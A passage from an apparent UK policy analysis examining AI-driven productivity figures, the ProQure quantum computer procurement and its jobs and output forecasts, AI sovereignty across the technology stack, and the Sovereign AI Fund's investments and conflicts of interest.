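Part of the apparent improvement comes from this change. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) explains that the old method overstated hours worked and so understated growth in output per hour. Average growth for 2009 to 2019 is now 1.3 per cent a year instead of 0.7. The revision also weakens the claim in Reeves's lecture that Britain had the G7's sharpest productivity slowdown, because the OBR found that Britain's slowdown was closer to other countries' than earlier data had suggested. Output per worker, which matters more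 for incomes, has changed little.

AI's contribution would be hard to see in these figures even if the OECD were right. In DSIT's medium scenario, corrected for the starting level, AI would have added only about a third of a percentage point a year between 2024 and 2026. Productivity growth ordinarily swings by far more than that, and annual growth in output per hour fell from 4.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.6 per cent in the fourth, according to *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026).

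Figures for separate industries are more useful, because AI should help some much sooner than others. The OBR compared yearly growth in output per worker before the pandemic with growth since late 2024:

| Industry | 2016 to 2019 | Late 2024 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Professional, scientific and technical | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1% | 3.2% |
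| Finance and insurance | 2.5% | 0.3% |

The first two rows are consistent with an early AI boom, but the other two are not, because hotels and restaurants use little AI and finance is among its heaviest users. In August, the Resolution Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom* (2026) reported faster productivity growth in 12 of 19 sectors but cautioned against crediting AI too early. The information and communication sector, which includes the companies that make AI, was contributing only slightly more to national productivity than in the late 2010s.

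AI companies' own sales are easier to find. GDP grew by 0.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and the ONS named AI and cloud firms among the causes (Young, 2026, *UK economy grows 0.7 per cent in third quarter*). These firms contribute to growth by producing AI, while the OECD's estimate depends on other businesses using it.

Britain may be behind schedule on extensive AI use. About one in twenty firms used AI extensively in June 2026, according to the Resolution Foundation, which is roughly the share DSIT assumed for 2024. DSIT's curves implied 7 or 8 per cent by June 2026. "Extensive" use is not quite the same as the OECD's measure, regular use in core business, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Even so, the share of firms using any AI, which has risen quickly, is the wrong figure to use in the OECD's calculation.

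### Adopting fast or adopting first

The OECD's calculation for Britain does not depend on what other countries do. If 60 per cent of British firms build AI into their core business, the calculated gain is the same whether the American figure is 40 or 80 per cent. Much of Britain's advantage over some other G7 countries also comes from its mix of industries. The five sectors most exposed to AI make up about 23 per cent of its economy, compared with around 15 per cent in Germany, Italy and Japan.

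The UK government argued in June that speed relative to other countries also matters, because industries that adopt AI slowly could lose business to faster competitors abroad. This is plausible for banks, law firms and software companies with foreign clients, but it hardly applies to care homes or hairdressers. British customers would also gain from cheaper imports if foreign suppliers became more productive. The OECD is still researching how trade changes the benefits of AI, so nobody can yet say how much of the gain Britain would lose by adopting it more slowly than its rivals.

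The benefit of adopting AI at all is much better supported. If AI were no better than the 2023 models, Britain would gain about 0.66 points a year by reaching 47 per cent adoption by 2034 and coming second to the US, compared with 0.39 by reaching only 30 per cent but leading the G7.

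## The plan to buy quantum computers, and the forecast of 100,000 jobs and £212bn

The largest item in the March package was up to £1bn to buy quantum computers, which have little to do with AI adoption. Ministers supported it with a separate forecast of more than 100,000 jobs and £212bn over the next two decades. Forecasts of AI's effects can start from measurements of people using it at work, but quantum computers have so little commercial use that any forecast for them has to assume when they will become useful.

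### How a quantum computer works

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be single atoms, particles of light or tiny electrical circuits. Until someone measures it, a qubit can be in a superposition, or combination, of 0 and 1. Each possible result has a number called an amplitude, and squaring the amplitude gives the chance of that result. For example, a qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 has a 36 per cent chance of giving 0 and a 64 per cent chance of giving 1.

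A group of qubits has one amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s. Two qubits have four amplitudes, ten have 1,024, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The Treasury probably meant this when it wrote, in *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, that a quantum system "can explore dozens of potential answers at once". The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade used almost the same words in December, in *Britain's quantum pioneers backed to kickstart new era of reindustrialisation* (2026).

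"Dozens" is an odd choice, since six qubits already have 64 combinations. The more serious mistake is overlooking that measuring the qubits gives only one result and destroys the superposition. If a computer gave every possible answer the same amplitude and then measured the qubits, it would return one answer at random, which is no better than guessing.

Quantum computers get their advantage from interference. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other out. Suppose a qubit starts at 0, and an operation gives 0 and 1 equal amplitudes of about 0.71. Measuring it now would give either result with equal probability. But if the computer repeats the operation without measuring, there are two routes to each result. The routes to 1 have amplitudes of +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, while the routes to 0 have +0.5 each, which add up to 1, so the qubit is now certain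 to give 0.

A quantum program arranges many such steps so that wrong answers cancel and right ones reinforce each other. Researchers know how to do this only for some kinds of problem. To find one correct entry in an unsorted list of a million, an ordinary computer needs 500,000 tries on average and a quantum computer about 785 steps. That is far fewer, but a machine that really tried every answer at once would need only one step. Each quantum step is also much slower, so the quantum computer may save little or no time.

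### Errors and how to correct them

Heat, stray fields and imperfect controls easily disturb qubits. On the best machines, an operation linking two qubits typically goes wrong between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times. At one error per 1,000 operations, a program with 1,000 operations has a 37 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake. With 10,000 operations, the chance is about one in 22,000.

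Ordinary computers can protect a bit by storing three copies and using the majority value. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 0.03 per cent of the time. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so engineers spread the information in one reliable "logical" qubit across many physical ones. They repeatedly check whether groups of these qubits still match, without reading the information itself. An ordinary processor then uses the results to work out which errors have occurred.

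Adding physical qubits makes a logical qubit more reliable only if their error rate is below a certain threshold. Otherwise, the extra qubits introduce more errors than they help to fix. A fault-tolerant computer can keep correcting errors quickly enough to run long programs.

### What the machines might do, and when

The most promising use of quantum computers is simulating molecules and materials. Electrons follow quantum rules, and an ordinary computer soon runs out of memory for the amplitudes it would have to track. Better simulations could help chemists find drugs, catalysts and battery materials. A large quantum computer could also break some widely used encryption, which gives governments a strong reason to want one but does little for growth. The case for using quantum computers in scheduling, logistics and finance is weaker, because many of the known methods offer speedups like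 the one for searching a list.

Current machines are far too small and unreliable for most of this. Quantinuum's Helios, one of the most advanced, has 98 qubits, according to EconoTimes' *UK Selects Quantinuum to Develop and Operate Trapped-Ion Quantum Testbed* (2026). In recent tests, a processor worked out error corrections while Helios was running, but the final decoding for the most complex test happened afterwards. The National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC) in Oxfordshire has a 100-qubit machine from Infleqtion, and IonQ plans a 256-qubit one in Cambridge, according to PostQuantum's *UK Commits £2 Billion to Quantum Technologies, Launches First-of-Its-Kind Procurement Programme* (2026).

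By comparison, Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a common form of encryption would take just under a million physical qubits. In 2019 he and a colleague had estimated 20 million, so better methods, as well as better hardware, are narrowing the gap between the machines that exist and the one needed.

In 2023 the British government set a target of having quantum computers in the UK by 2035 that can perform a trillion operations. For a program of that length to have a reasonable chance of success, the error rate would have to be about one in a trillion operations. Error correction can in principle achieve that, but engineers have yet to do it on anything like this scale.

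### From prototypes to a purchase

The purchase programme is called ProQure: Scaling UK Quantum Computing. NQCC's *The UK has thrown down the gauntlet on quantum* describes how companies build prototypes, experts assess them, and the most promising companies then deliver larger machines. The UK Government's *Funding competition Contracts for Innovation* lists the funding and dates.

| Stage | When | What companies do | Money |
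|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | October 2026 to September 2028 | Build a prototype and open it to independent testing | Up to £14m each |
| Phase 2 | After phase 1, no dates set | Build a complete computer for practical problems | Up to £75m each |
| Purchase | After 2030 | Bid in a separate process, which may be competitive | Up to £1bn in total |

On 5 December the government named eleven winners for phase 1, one more than Innovate UK had planned. They will share just over £140m, or almost £13m each. Three of the seven in the table have foreign parent companies.

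| Company | Parent's home | Qubits | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegiq | UK | Light | A prototype made of modular chips |
| ORCA Computing | UK | Light | A machine linked to Britain's supercomputers |
| OQC | UK | Superconducting circuits | A test system for error correction |
| Quantum Motion | UK | Electron spins in silicon | A computer for materials, battery and chemistry problems |
| Diraq | Australia | Electron spins in silicon | An open test system for error correction research |
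| IonQ | US | Trapped ions | A 256-qubit computer at the NQCC |
| Quantinuum | US | Trapped ions | A test system, with work on networking and error correction |

Under an £11.8m phase 1 contract, for example, ORCA will build a computer called Omura that uses rubidium atoms to make particles of light interact, according to Constantin (2026), in *ORCA’s photon gate ‘does not need any cryogenics’, its CEO says*. Particles of light do not normally affect one another, so operations on two qubits at once take a lot of resources. The rubidium atoms need lasers and a small vacuum chamber, but no extreme cooling, so later versions might run in an ordinary data centre.

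Innovate UK deliberately chose a range of technologies, which makes sense while nobody knows which will work at scale. Charlotte Deane of UKRI said the programme would also gather evidence to shape future technologies and jobs (Woollacott, 2026, *Government backs 11 quantum firms with £140m investment*).

Every project must produce a "testbed", a working system that outsiders can program, before July 2028. The competition rules set no minimum number of qubits and no maximum error rate. Applicants propose their own measurable targets, and Innovate UK pays them quarterly for the milestones they reach. This is reasonable because a light-based prototype and a silicon one may have quite different strengths. It also means the government has postponed the hard decision of how good a machine must be before the state will buy it.

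The programme may already be running late. Projects were due to start on 1 October, but EconoTimes reported that the awards were still subject to final contracts on 5 December. Companies cannot start until Innovate UK approves their contracts. A company that starts in January 2027 will have 18 months to open its testbed instead of 21.

Most of the eleven will probably not win a phase 2 contract. The government's four-year plan includes a little over £500m for quantum computing. If all the money left after phase 1 went to phase 2, it would pay for four or five contracts of £75m, but the same budget also has to fund other work.

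The target dates also vary. Kendall told Parliament that Britain would buy and install large-scale quantum computers "by the early 2030s". Ian Walmsley, a physicist who co-founded ORCA, described the aim as owning a fault-tolerant one by 2035 (Indaco, 2026, *Oxford-affiliated companies selected to help build UK’s first fault-tolerant quantum computer*). A large machine installed in 2032 that made too many errors to run long programs would meet Kendall's promise, but it would not be fault-tolerant.

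### Which companies count as British

In the lecture, Reeves promised to buy from "the first UK companies" to make quantum computers successfully at commercial scale. UKRI, however, invited companies "from across the globe" to take part, and the rules let an organisation based in any country lead a project if most of the work takes place in the UK. Most listeners would have taken Reeves to mean British firms, especially since she also said the government would not be agnostic about who makes things.

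The government now describes the winners as "UK-based". That is accurate for Quantinuum, which employs more than 200 people in London, Cambridge and Oxford. Its shares trade in New York, and it was formed when Cambridge Quantum merged with part of the American company Honeywell. Quantinuum (2026) announced its award on the day the government published the list.

The consultant Marin Ivezic, writing for PostQuantum, had asked how much of the money would go to foreign vendors setting up in Britain, and thought the choice of companies would show this. At least three of the eleven companies chosen have foreign parents, so a fair amount of the money would go to foreign vendors.

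Excluding foreign companies would have ruled out some of the strongest designs, and it could not have guaranteed British ownership by the time of the purchase. IonQ's entry comes from Oxford Ionics, a University of Oxford spin-out that was British-owned until IonQ bought it in 2025. Winning a large government order also makes a company more attractive to foreign buyers.

### How a promise to buy is supposed to work

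Reeves called the plan an "advance commitment". In an advance market commitment, a customer promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if a supplier makes one that meets a set standard. The government has promised something similar for AI chips.

The government pays research grants whether or not the work succeeds, but when it promises to buy a product, it pays only for a result. Companies and their investors therefore bear the cost of failure, and ministers do not have to guess which technology will win. The promise can also reassure investors who worry that, with only one large customer, a company might spend heavily on development and then find that the government will pay only a little more than the cost of production.

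The promise works only if investors believe it. Suppose a company needs £100m to develop a machine and has a 30 per cent chance of meeting the standard. If the order would earn it £500m above production costs, the expected return is £150m, and the investment is worth making. But if investors see only a 50 per cent chance that a later government will honour the promise, the expected return falls to £75m, and the investment is no longer worth making.

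The best-known advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. From 2009, Britain, four other countries and the Gates Foundation backed a legally binding promise of $1.5bn. Manufacturers whose vaccines met a published standard received $7 a dose at first, and in return agreed to supply poor countries for years afterwards at no more than $3.50. These vaccines were already close to production, so the promise did more to get factories built than to encourage invention.

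ProQure is so far a series of research contracts, and the government has said it intends to buy quantum computers at the end. It has set no standard, price or number of machines for that purchase, and has not budgeted for it. It told applicants that phase 1 "does not involve the purchase of any solution" and makes nobody automatically eligible for a later purchase.

When the government sets a standard, a bad one could waste much of the money. Paying by the number of qubits, for instance, would reward a company for building many unreliable ones. In its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, DARPA, the US defence research agency, tests whether a computer can do work worth more than it costs to build and run. That is harder to measure than the number of qubits, but much closer to what taxpayers would want to know.

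Having one buyer is also a risk. If no drug company wants a quantum computer in 2032, the firm that sold one to the government may have no second customer. And if only one firm meets the standard, it can charge more because it will know the government has up to £1bn to spend.

It is also possible that no company will qualify. The government would then keep its £1bn, which is an advantage over grants, but companies that had raised money because of the promise would be in trouble. Ministers would face pressure to lower the standard so that they had a computer to open. Alternatively, the government might buy a machine that met the standard in 2031 but was obsolete by 2034.

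The companies that hope to sell are enthusiastic. Danyal Akarca of Callosum and the heads of Riverlane, Quantum Motion, OQC and Nu Quantum all praised the package in the Treasury's press release. James Palles-Dimmock of Quantum Motion said that such programmes give British companies the confidence to grow and attract investment. Yuval Boger of the American quantum company QuEra similarly argued in *Why the UK’s quantum procurement strategy matters more than the £2bn headline* that procurement matters more than the total because it creates confidence in a market.

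They have an obvious interest, but the argument is sound as far as it goes. A large order helps a young company more than the same sum spread over dozens of university projects. But such orders will not be enough by themselves. Digital Watch's *UK Government commits up to £2 billion to quantum technologies* reports warnings from people in the industry that private capital would be just as important. The Institute of Physics (IOP, 2026) welcomed the plan but asked for the widest possible access to support and for investment in skills.

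### Where the £212bn comes from

The forecast comes from Oxford Economics' *Ensuring that the UK can capture the benefits of quantum computing* (2025), commissioned by IBM and OQC, which both sell quantum computers. When the study came out, Gerald Mullally, then OQC's interim chief executive, called on the government to act as a "strategic investor, customer, and partner". Thirteen months later, ministers cited the study to support a plan to buy quantum computers, and OQC is now one of the eleven firms with phase 1 awards. Ministers should have told the public who paid for the forecast, although the funding does not make it wrong.

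Oxford Economics considered two cases, one where quantum computing becomes commercially useful in 2035 and one where it does so in 2029. IBM's *Oxford Economics Report* (2025) gives the extra output and the rise in productivity for each.

| Year | Useful from 2035 | Useful from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | £23bn (1%) | £95bn (5%) |
| 2040 | £98bn (4%) | £200bn (8%) |
| 2045 | £212bn (7%) | £239bn (8%) |
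| 2050 | £284bn (8%) | £285bn (8%) |

The £212bn is therefore the extra output in one year, 2045. The Treasury wrongly described it as "£212 billion of economic impact over the next two decades", and the business department repeated the error in December. A total of £212bn over 20 years would average £10.6bn a year, or about 0.4 per cent of the present economy. If the gains rise steadily between the years in the table, the forecast for 2035 to 2045 adds up to about £1.2tn, nearly six times the total ministers gave for two decades.

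In the scenario behind the £212bn forecast, quantum computing raises productivity by 1 per cent in 2035 and 7 per cent in 2045, a gain of about 0.6 percentage points a year between those dates. The forecast is harder to believe because that is three times the gain the OBR expects from AI, which a third of British businesses already use.

The figure depends heavily on the starting date. If useful machines arrived in 2040 instead of 2035, and the gains then followed the same path, productivity would be about 4 per cent higher in 2045, adding roughly £120bn to output that year. Neither case allows for the machines remaining uneconomic for longer than that, although £212bn comes from the more cautious of the two.

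Oxford Economics also expects gains by 2055 of 54 per cent in pharmaceuticals and electrical manufacturing, 33 per cent in defence, 32 per cent in business services and 24 per cent in finance. Quantum computers are well suited to the chemistry behind new drugs, though trials and manufacturing take up much of the time and cost of producing a medicine. The forecast for business services is more doubtful, because it is hard to see how a quantum computer would make an accountancy or recruitment firm a third more productive. Business services and finance together produce about a fifth of British output on the usual official definitions, so gains of this size there would account for well over half of the 8 per cent rise in the whole economy.

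Ivezic, whose company advises organisations on quantum technology, called the £212bn forecast "aspirational, not analytical". He argued that the evidence supports large effects in fewer industries than marketers suggest. He also thought the purchase timetable was ambitious, because it depends on engineers turning laboratory results on error correction into dependable national infrastructure within four or five years.

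BCG's forecast is much lower. In 2024 it estimated that quantum computing would create $450bn to $850bn of economic value worldwide by 2040. Britain produces a little over 3 per cent of world output, and the same share of BCG's total would be about £11bn to £21bn. Oxford Economics forecasts £98bn for that year, even in its slower case. Britain's large pharmaceutical and financial industries might give it a larger share, but a share five times as large is very unlikely. BCG's estimate is independent of IBM and OQC, but not of the industry, because BCG advises companies on quantum technology.

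Almost all the £212bn would come from using quantum computers. The companies that make them would contribute between £1.7bn and £3.8bn in 2045, less than 2 per cent of the total. A British drug company could get most of its gain from using an American machine. So the forecast is a much stronger reason to help British industry use the technology when it works than to buy early machines from companies based in Britain.

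### The 100,000 jobs

The jobs figure comes from the same study. In its most optimistic case, Oxford Economics projected that quantum computing would support 126,100 jobs in 2045, up from 5,100 in 2023. Ministers rounded this down to "more than 100,000".

Only 24 per cent of the jobs, or about 30,000 in 2045, would be in the quantum industry. The rest would be with suppliers or in businesses where quantum workers spend their wages, such as shops and cafés. In December the business department nevertheless described the 100,000 as "highly-skilled new jobs". Many would not be highly skilled, and some would not be new to the economy because the people who took them would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

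Estimates of the industry's present size cover different things. CBI's *What's the value of the quantum economy* puts the whole quantum economy, including suppliers and workers' spending, at £1.7bn and 20,000 full-time jobs. The companies themselves account for £840m of the £1.7bn. Oxford Economics put the direct output of quantum computing alone at £135m in 2023. On that narrower measure, output would have to grow 28-fold by 2045 to reach the optimistic case, and almost 13-fold to reach the pessimistic one.

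### Whether Britain is the first country to commit

The Treasury said that the UK would be the first country to commit to "rolling out Quantum computers at scale". The government's science department wrote about making and deploying them by the early 2030s. Kendall called the commitment the first of its kind in the world.

Australia can reasonably claim to have been first. In April 2024 its national government and the state of Queensland promised A$940m in shares, grants and loans to PsiQuantum, a company founded by British and Australian researchers, to build a large fault-tolerant quantum computer in Brisbane. Australia backed one chosen company rather than holding an open competition, as ProQure did. But it named a supplier, a site and a sum two years before Reeves's lecture, and Britain has still set only a maximum sum.

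France is an even closer precedent. In March 2024 its defence procurement agency launched PROQCIMA, a programme of about €500m in which five French companies compete through successive elimination rounds. It aims to have two prototypes with 128 logical qubits each by 2032, and machines with 2,048 by 2035. Britain's ProQure, which came later, also has prototypes, elimination rounds and a target date, but it still lacks technical thresholds. France did not make as large a promise to buy finished computers.

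DARPA's programme in the US also predates ProQure. It includes no commitment to buy, but could pay a company about $300m for development and testing, about three times the most that ProQure offers in phase 2. Chris Ballance of IonQ, which takes part in both, said the two programmes set "the most rigorous bar any government has set for quantum computing", according to Indaco. IonQ benefits from that reputation, but the comparison is fair in one respect, since both governments require companies to submit to independent tests.

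Japan and the EU have gone further in buying machines, though small ones. A Japanese state research institute ordered a computer from QuEra in 2024 for about $41m, and the country's RIKEN laboratory has a 56-qubit Quantinuum machine. In 2022 the EU's supercomputing body chose six sites for quantum computers, in a programme worth over €100m. None of these machines is large enough to do what ministers hope for from ProQure.

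Britain appears to be the first country to announce an open competition leading to a purchase of large quantum computers worth up to £1bn. UKRI came closest to this claim when it said that no other country had committed to a roll-out "at this scale". The broader claim to be first is wrong, because Australia had already committed public money to building a large quantum computer on its own soil.

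## AI sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology

Ministers want quantum computers in Britain partly so that no other country can cut off Britain's access to them, and they make the same argument about AI. AI sovereignty is a country's ability to obtain, run and shape the AI it depends on without another state or company being able to prevent it from doing so.

In June 2026, the US government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two powerful AI models that the American company Anthropic had just launched. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer worldwide, according to Hazell (2026) in *UK Sovereign AI*. Hazell, who works at the Bristol centre that runs the public supercomputer Isambard-AI, wrote that British firms had already begun building on the new technology. Stan (2026) reported in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that George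 Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, argued in October that the UK needs its own AI because others could cut off access to foreign systems.

### Four meanings of sovereignty

Politicians use the word for at least four aims, which call for different policies.

| Aim | What it protects against | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the technology | A foreign owner moving the work abroad or refusing to sell | The British owner sells up, or relies on foreign parts |
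| Running it on home soil | Damaged cables, shortages abroad, foreign access to data | The supplier withdraws the software |
| Being able to switch supplier | One company failing, leaving or raising its prices | All the alternatives answer to the same foreign government |
| Holding something others need | Other countries cutting Britain off at no cost to themselves | Others can replace it, or Britain dares not withhold it |

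The American order restricted who could use the models, wherever they ran, so British data centres would not have helped in June. A firm that could switch quickly to OpenAI or Google would have lost little, but those companies are American too, and a wider order could have covered them. The safest firms were those using "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, because nobody can remotely withdraw a copy that runs on the user's own computers. This protection doesn't depend on the model having a British owner, but several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, which raises security worries.

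Reeves's "sovereign edge" mainly means having something others need. She wanted to find the parts of the supply chain where British capabilities would bring "maximum leverage". She also wanted some ownership, through national champions that start, grow and stay in Britain. She rejected a "sovereign wall", which would mean trying to own everything and shutting out foreign technology. Her plans for compute focused on locating it in Britain. She said least about the ability to switch suppliers, although this is often the cheapest protection, since a company can get much of it by writing its software to work with more than one model.

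Her colleague Narayan took a similar line in June, according to Hazell, saying that sovereignty meant having enough leverage for Britain to make its own choices on the technologies that matter. In November, *'Digital sovereignty should be about choice, not walls'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that most Britons now see dependence on technology as a national security issue.

### Why Britain cannot own every layer

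The AI stack has four main layers: chips, the data centres that house them, the models that run on them, and the applications people use. Reeves said little about why Britain can't own all four, but the reasons are easy to find.

Cost is one obstacle to AI sovereignty. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030 to protect its interests. The Dutch-based company Nebius has committed about £1.7bn to bring its British capacity to 65 megawatts, or at least £26m a megawatt. At that price, 6 gigawatts would cost more than £150bn, well over twice DSIT's entire four-year budget.

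Money alone would not make the UK self-sufficient in advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Both companies built their expertise over decades, and even the US depends on them. To cover its costs, a new British factory would have to win customers around the world from TSMC.

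A country that tried to do everything would also use worse AI in the meantime. If ministers made banks and hospitals wait for a British equivalent of each foreign product, adoption would slow and Britain would lose some of the productivity gains Reeves hoped for. It therefore makes sense to specialise and trade for the rest.

But specialising brings leverage only if the speciality is hard to replace and the government can credibly withhold it. Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, is the best British example. The Financial Times reported in 2022 that Arm would not sell its most advanced designs to the Chinese company Alibaba, because it expected the British and American governments to refuse export licences. So Britain has some leverage from chip design, but it would be far more reluctant to use it against the US, its closest ally, its main supplier of AI and the home of many of Arm's largest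 customers.

### Dependence at each layer

| Layer | Signs of dependence | British strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Isambard-AI runs on 5,400 chips from Nvidia; Zenith, in Cambridge, uses AMD's | Design, at Arm and start-ups such as Fractile and Olix |
| Data centres | Amazon and Microsoft each have 30 to 40 per cent of the British cloud market | Public supercomputers; sites that BT and Nscale are building |
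| Models | The leading providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are American | Researchers; a British coding model due in late 2026 |
| Applications | 88 per cent of businesses with AI mainly use free or bought software | A large number of AI start-ups |

Britain and the United States can depend on each other's technology. Isambard-AI, Britain's best-known AI supercomputer, uses Grace Hopper chips from the American company Nvidia. Each chip combines an Nvidia graphics processor with a central processor based on designs by Arm, a Cambridge company. A Taiwanese firm manufactures the chips, so neither Britain nor the United States could make the machine alone.

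The cloud figures come from a 2025 inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Amazon and Microsoft run many of their data centres in Britain, so a customer can keep data in the country and still depend entirely on a foreign company. American law can also require American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

Britain may struggle even to build the data centres it wants. According to *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026), Healey's Budget promised them faster electricity connections, but projects were stalling in planning. Hazell noted that Europe hosts only about 5 per cent of the world's data centres and that British energy costs are structurally higher.

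Of businesses using AI, 45 per cent relied on free applications, 43 per cent bought ready-made ones and 12 per cent developed their own, according to ONS figures in *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026). The figures don't show which countries the applications came from, and some of those bought will be British. But a company that builds its own AI tool usually builds it on someone else's model, so the share of firms that could carry on without American technology is probably well below 12 per cent.

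The ONS concluded that British companies probably license much of their AI from abroad instead of owning it. Firms can become more productive with licensed AI, but some of the gain leaves the country as fees, and the supplier can change the terms.

### What counts as a British company

In the lecture, Reeves called Britain "the birthplace" of DeepMind, Wayve and Arm, and said that businesses like these would give the country a foothold in AI. All three were founded in Britain, but foreign companies own or control DeepMind and Arm and have invested heavily in Wayve.

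Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind still employs many of its researchers in London, but Google decides which products use their work and who can buy those products.

The Japanese investment company SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for £24bn and kept about 90 per cent of it when Arm's shares began trading in New York in 2023. The UK government still counts Arm as British, and its *UK AI Hardware Plan* calls Arm the country's most valuable company.

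Wayve, which makes software for self-driving cars, has the best claim of the three. It is based in London and one of its founders runs it. But SoftBank led a $1.05bn investment in Wayve in 2024, and AMD, Arm and Qualcomm put in another $60m in April 2026, according to IT Pro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) praised Wayve as "a fantastic British company", but the first supporters she listed were the foreign carmakers Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis.

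Whether foreign ownership matters depends on the aim. A company that employs a thousand engineers in Cambridge brings wages, skills and tax revenue to Britain whoever owns it. British export law also applies to its work there, as Arm found with Alibaba. But the owner decides where to build the next laboratory, and a foreign government may be able to pressure the owner.

Foreign investment is also hard to avoid, because few British investors can put hundreds of millions of pounds into one company. The Datatech Times' *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate* (2026) described an analysis in which only three of the ten best-funded companies in Britain's "sovereign AI stack" clearly qualified for the label.

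Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block foreign takeovers of companies in sensitive fields, including AI and computer hardware, even if the government owns no stake in them. If ministers used this power often, investors would pay less for British start-ups, because many investors expect to make their money by selling to a large American company.

### How the Sovereign AI Fund works

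The Sovereign AI Fund is meant to make staying in Britain more attractive. It works like a venture capital firm, which buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few will become very valuable. Its £500m came from money the government had already promised. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £60m and a new area for investment in October.

According to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, the fund offers companies four kinds of help:

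- It usually buys between £1m and £10m of shares, on the same terms as private investors.
- It gives free use of public supercomputers, up to a million processor hours for each start-up. That is enough to run 114 chips non-stop for a year, or the whole of Isambard-AI for nearly eight days.
- It speeds up visas for foreign specialists. Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) reported a promise of decisions within one working day.
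- It offers research awards and contracts of up to £10m, and has a £100m scheme for buying AI for public services.

Computing time is probably the most distinctive part of the offer. If a start-up would otherwise pay £2 per processor-hour, a million hours would save it £2m without its founders giving up any shares. The fund had announced only five equity investments by August but had backed eleven companies by September, so some of the others probably received computing time without selling a stake.

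The fund's original priorities were computing infrastructure, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, and the testing of AI for safety and reliability. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* reported that the fund chose fields in which Britain already had what it needed to lead. This fits Reeves's argument for specialising, but the five fields are so broad that they exclude few ambitious AI companies.

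### Who runs it, and their other interests

James Wise chairs the fund while remaining a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton. Suzanne Ashman, who became the fund's managing partner in May 2026, had spent a decade in venture capital and was a partner at the funds LocalGlobe and Latitude. People like them know which companies are promising, partly because they or their colleagues have already invested in some of them. Those investments can also create conflicts of interest.

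On 4 December, Charlie Williamson (2026) reported in The Nerve that Ashman could profit from three companies in which the fund has invested. Williamson relied on a private disclosure that the business department had sent to The Nerve by mistake. Ashman holds "carried interest", a share of investment profits that goes to a fund's managers, in 17 vehicles that LocalGlobe and Latitude set up. Three of these relate to investments in CuspAI and Olix. She also holds a direct investment in a third company.

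The documents show that Ashman declared these interests to the department. Her statement is dated 10 November, months after the fund invested in CuspAI and Olix, but she may have made earlier declarations. Holding these interests does not show that she influenced a decision.

Declaring an interest lets officials manage a conflict but does not remove it. Her former firms also invested in the latest funding rounds of both companies, and public money in the same round can make those firms' stakes more valuable. The usual safeguard is to keep the person out of any decision about the company. If the fund published each manager's relevant interests and the deals they stepped aside from, taxpayers could learn about conflicts from the fund itself instead of from a misdirected email.

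### What the fund has bought

The fund had made at least seven equity investments by early December 2026.

| Company | What it does | Announced | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | AI infrastructure | April | None for the fund's stake |
| Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns from experience | By 20 May | None for the fund's stake |
| Isomorphic Labs | Medicine design | By 20 May | None for the fund's stake |
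| CuspAI | AI for designing materials | By August | None for the fund's stake |
| Olix | AI chips | 3 August | None for the fund's stake |
| Fractile | AI chips | 11 November | Round of over £500m; company worth over £5bn |
| Agon | Autonomous defence systems | 23 November | Round of $70m; company worth $450m |

In DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, the government says that, like most venture funds, it keeps the individual sums secret because they are commercially sensitive. But a private fund reports to its investors. This fund invests taxpayers' money, and without the sums taxpayers cannot work out whether it has made or lost money on a company.

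Based on published figures, a £10m investment from the Sovereign AI Fund, the top of its usual range, would buy about 0.2 per cent of Fractile or 3 per cent of Agon. Neither stake would let the government stop a sale or a move abroad. The government's "golden shares" in the defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce limit foreign control, however few other shares the government owns. The fund advertises "market terms", which suggests that it does not usually ask for such powers.

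Other investors make it hard to separate British companies from foreign ones. According to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), Fractile's backers include CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) lists Isomorphic Labs among the sovereign fund's first three investments. The fund is meant to reduce dependence on American technology, but Alphabet set up Isomorphic as an offshoot of DeepMind. Supporting British drug research may still be worthwhile, but buying shares in Isomorphic does little to reduce Britain's dependence on Google.

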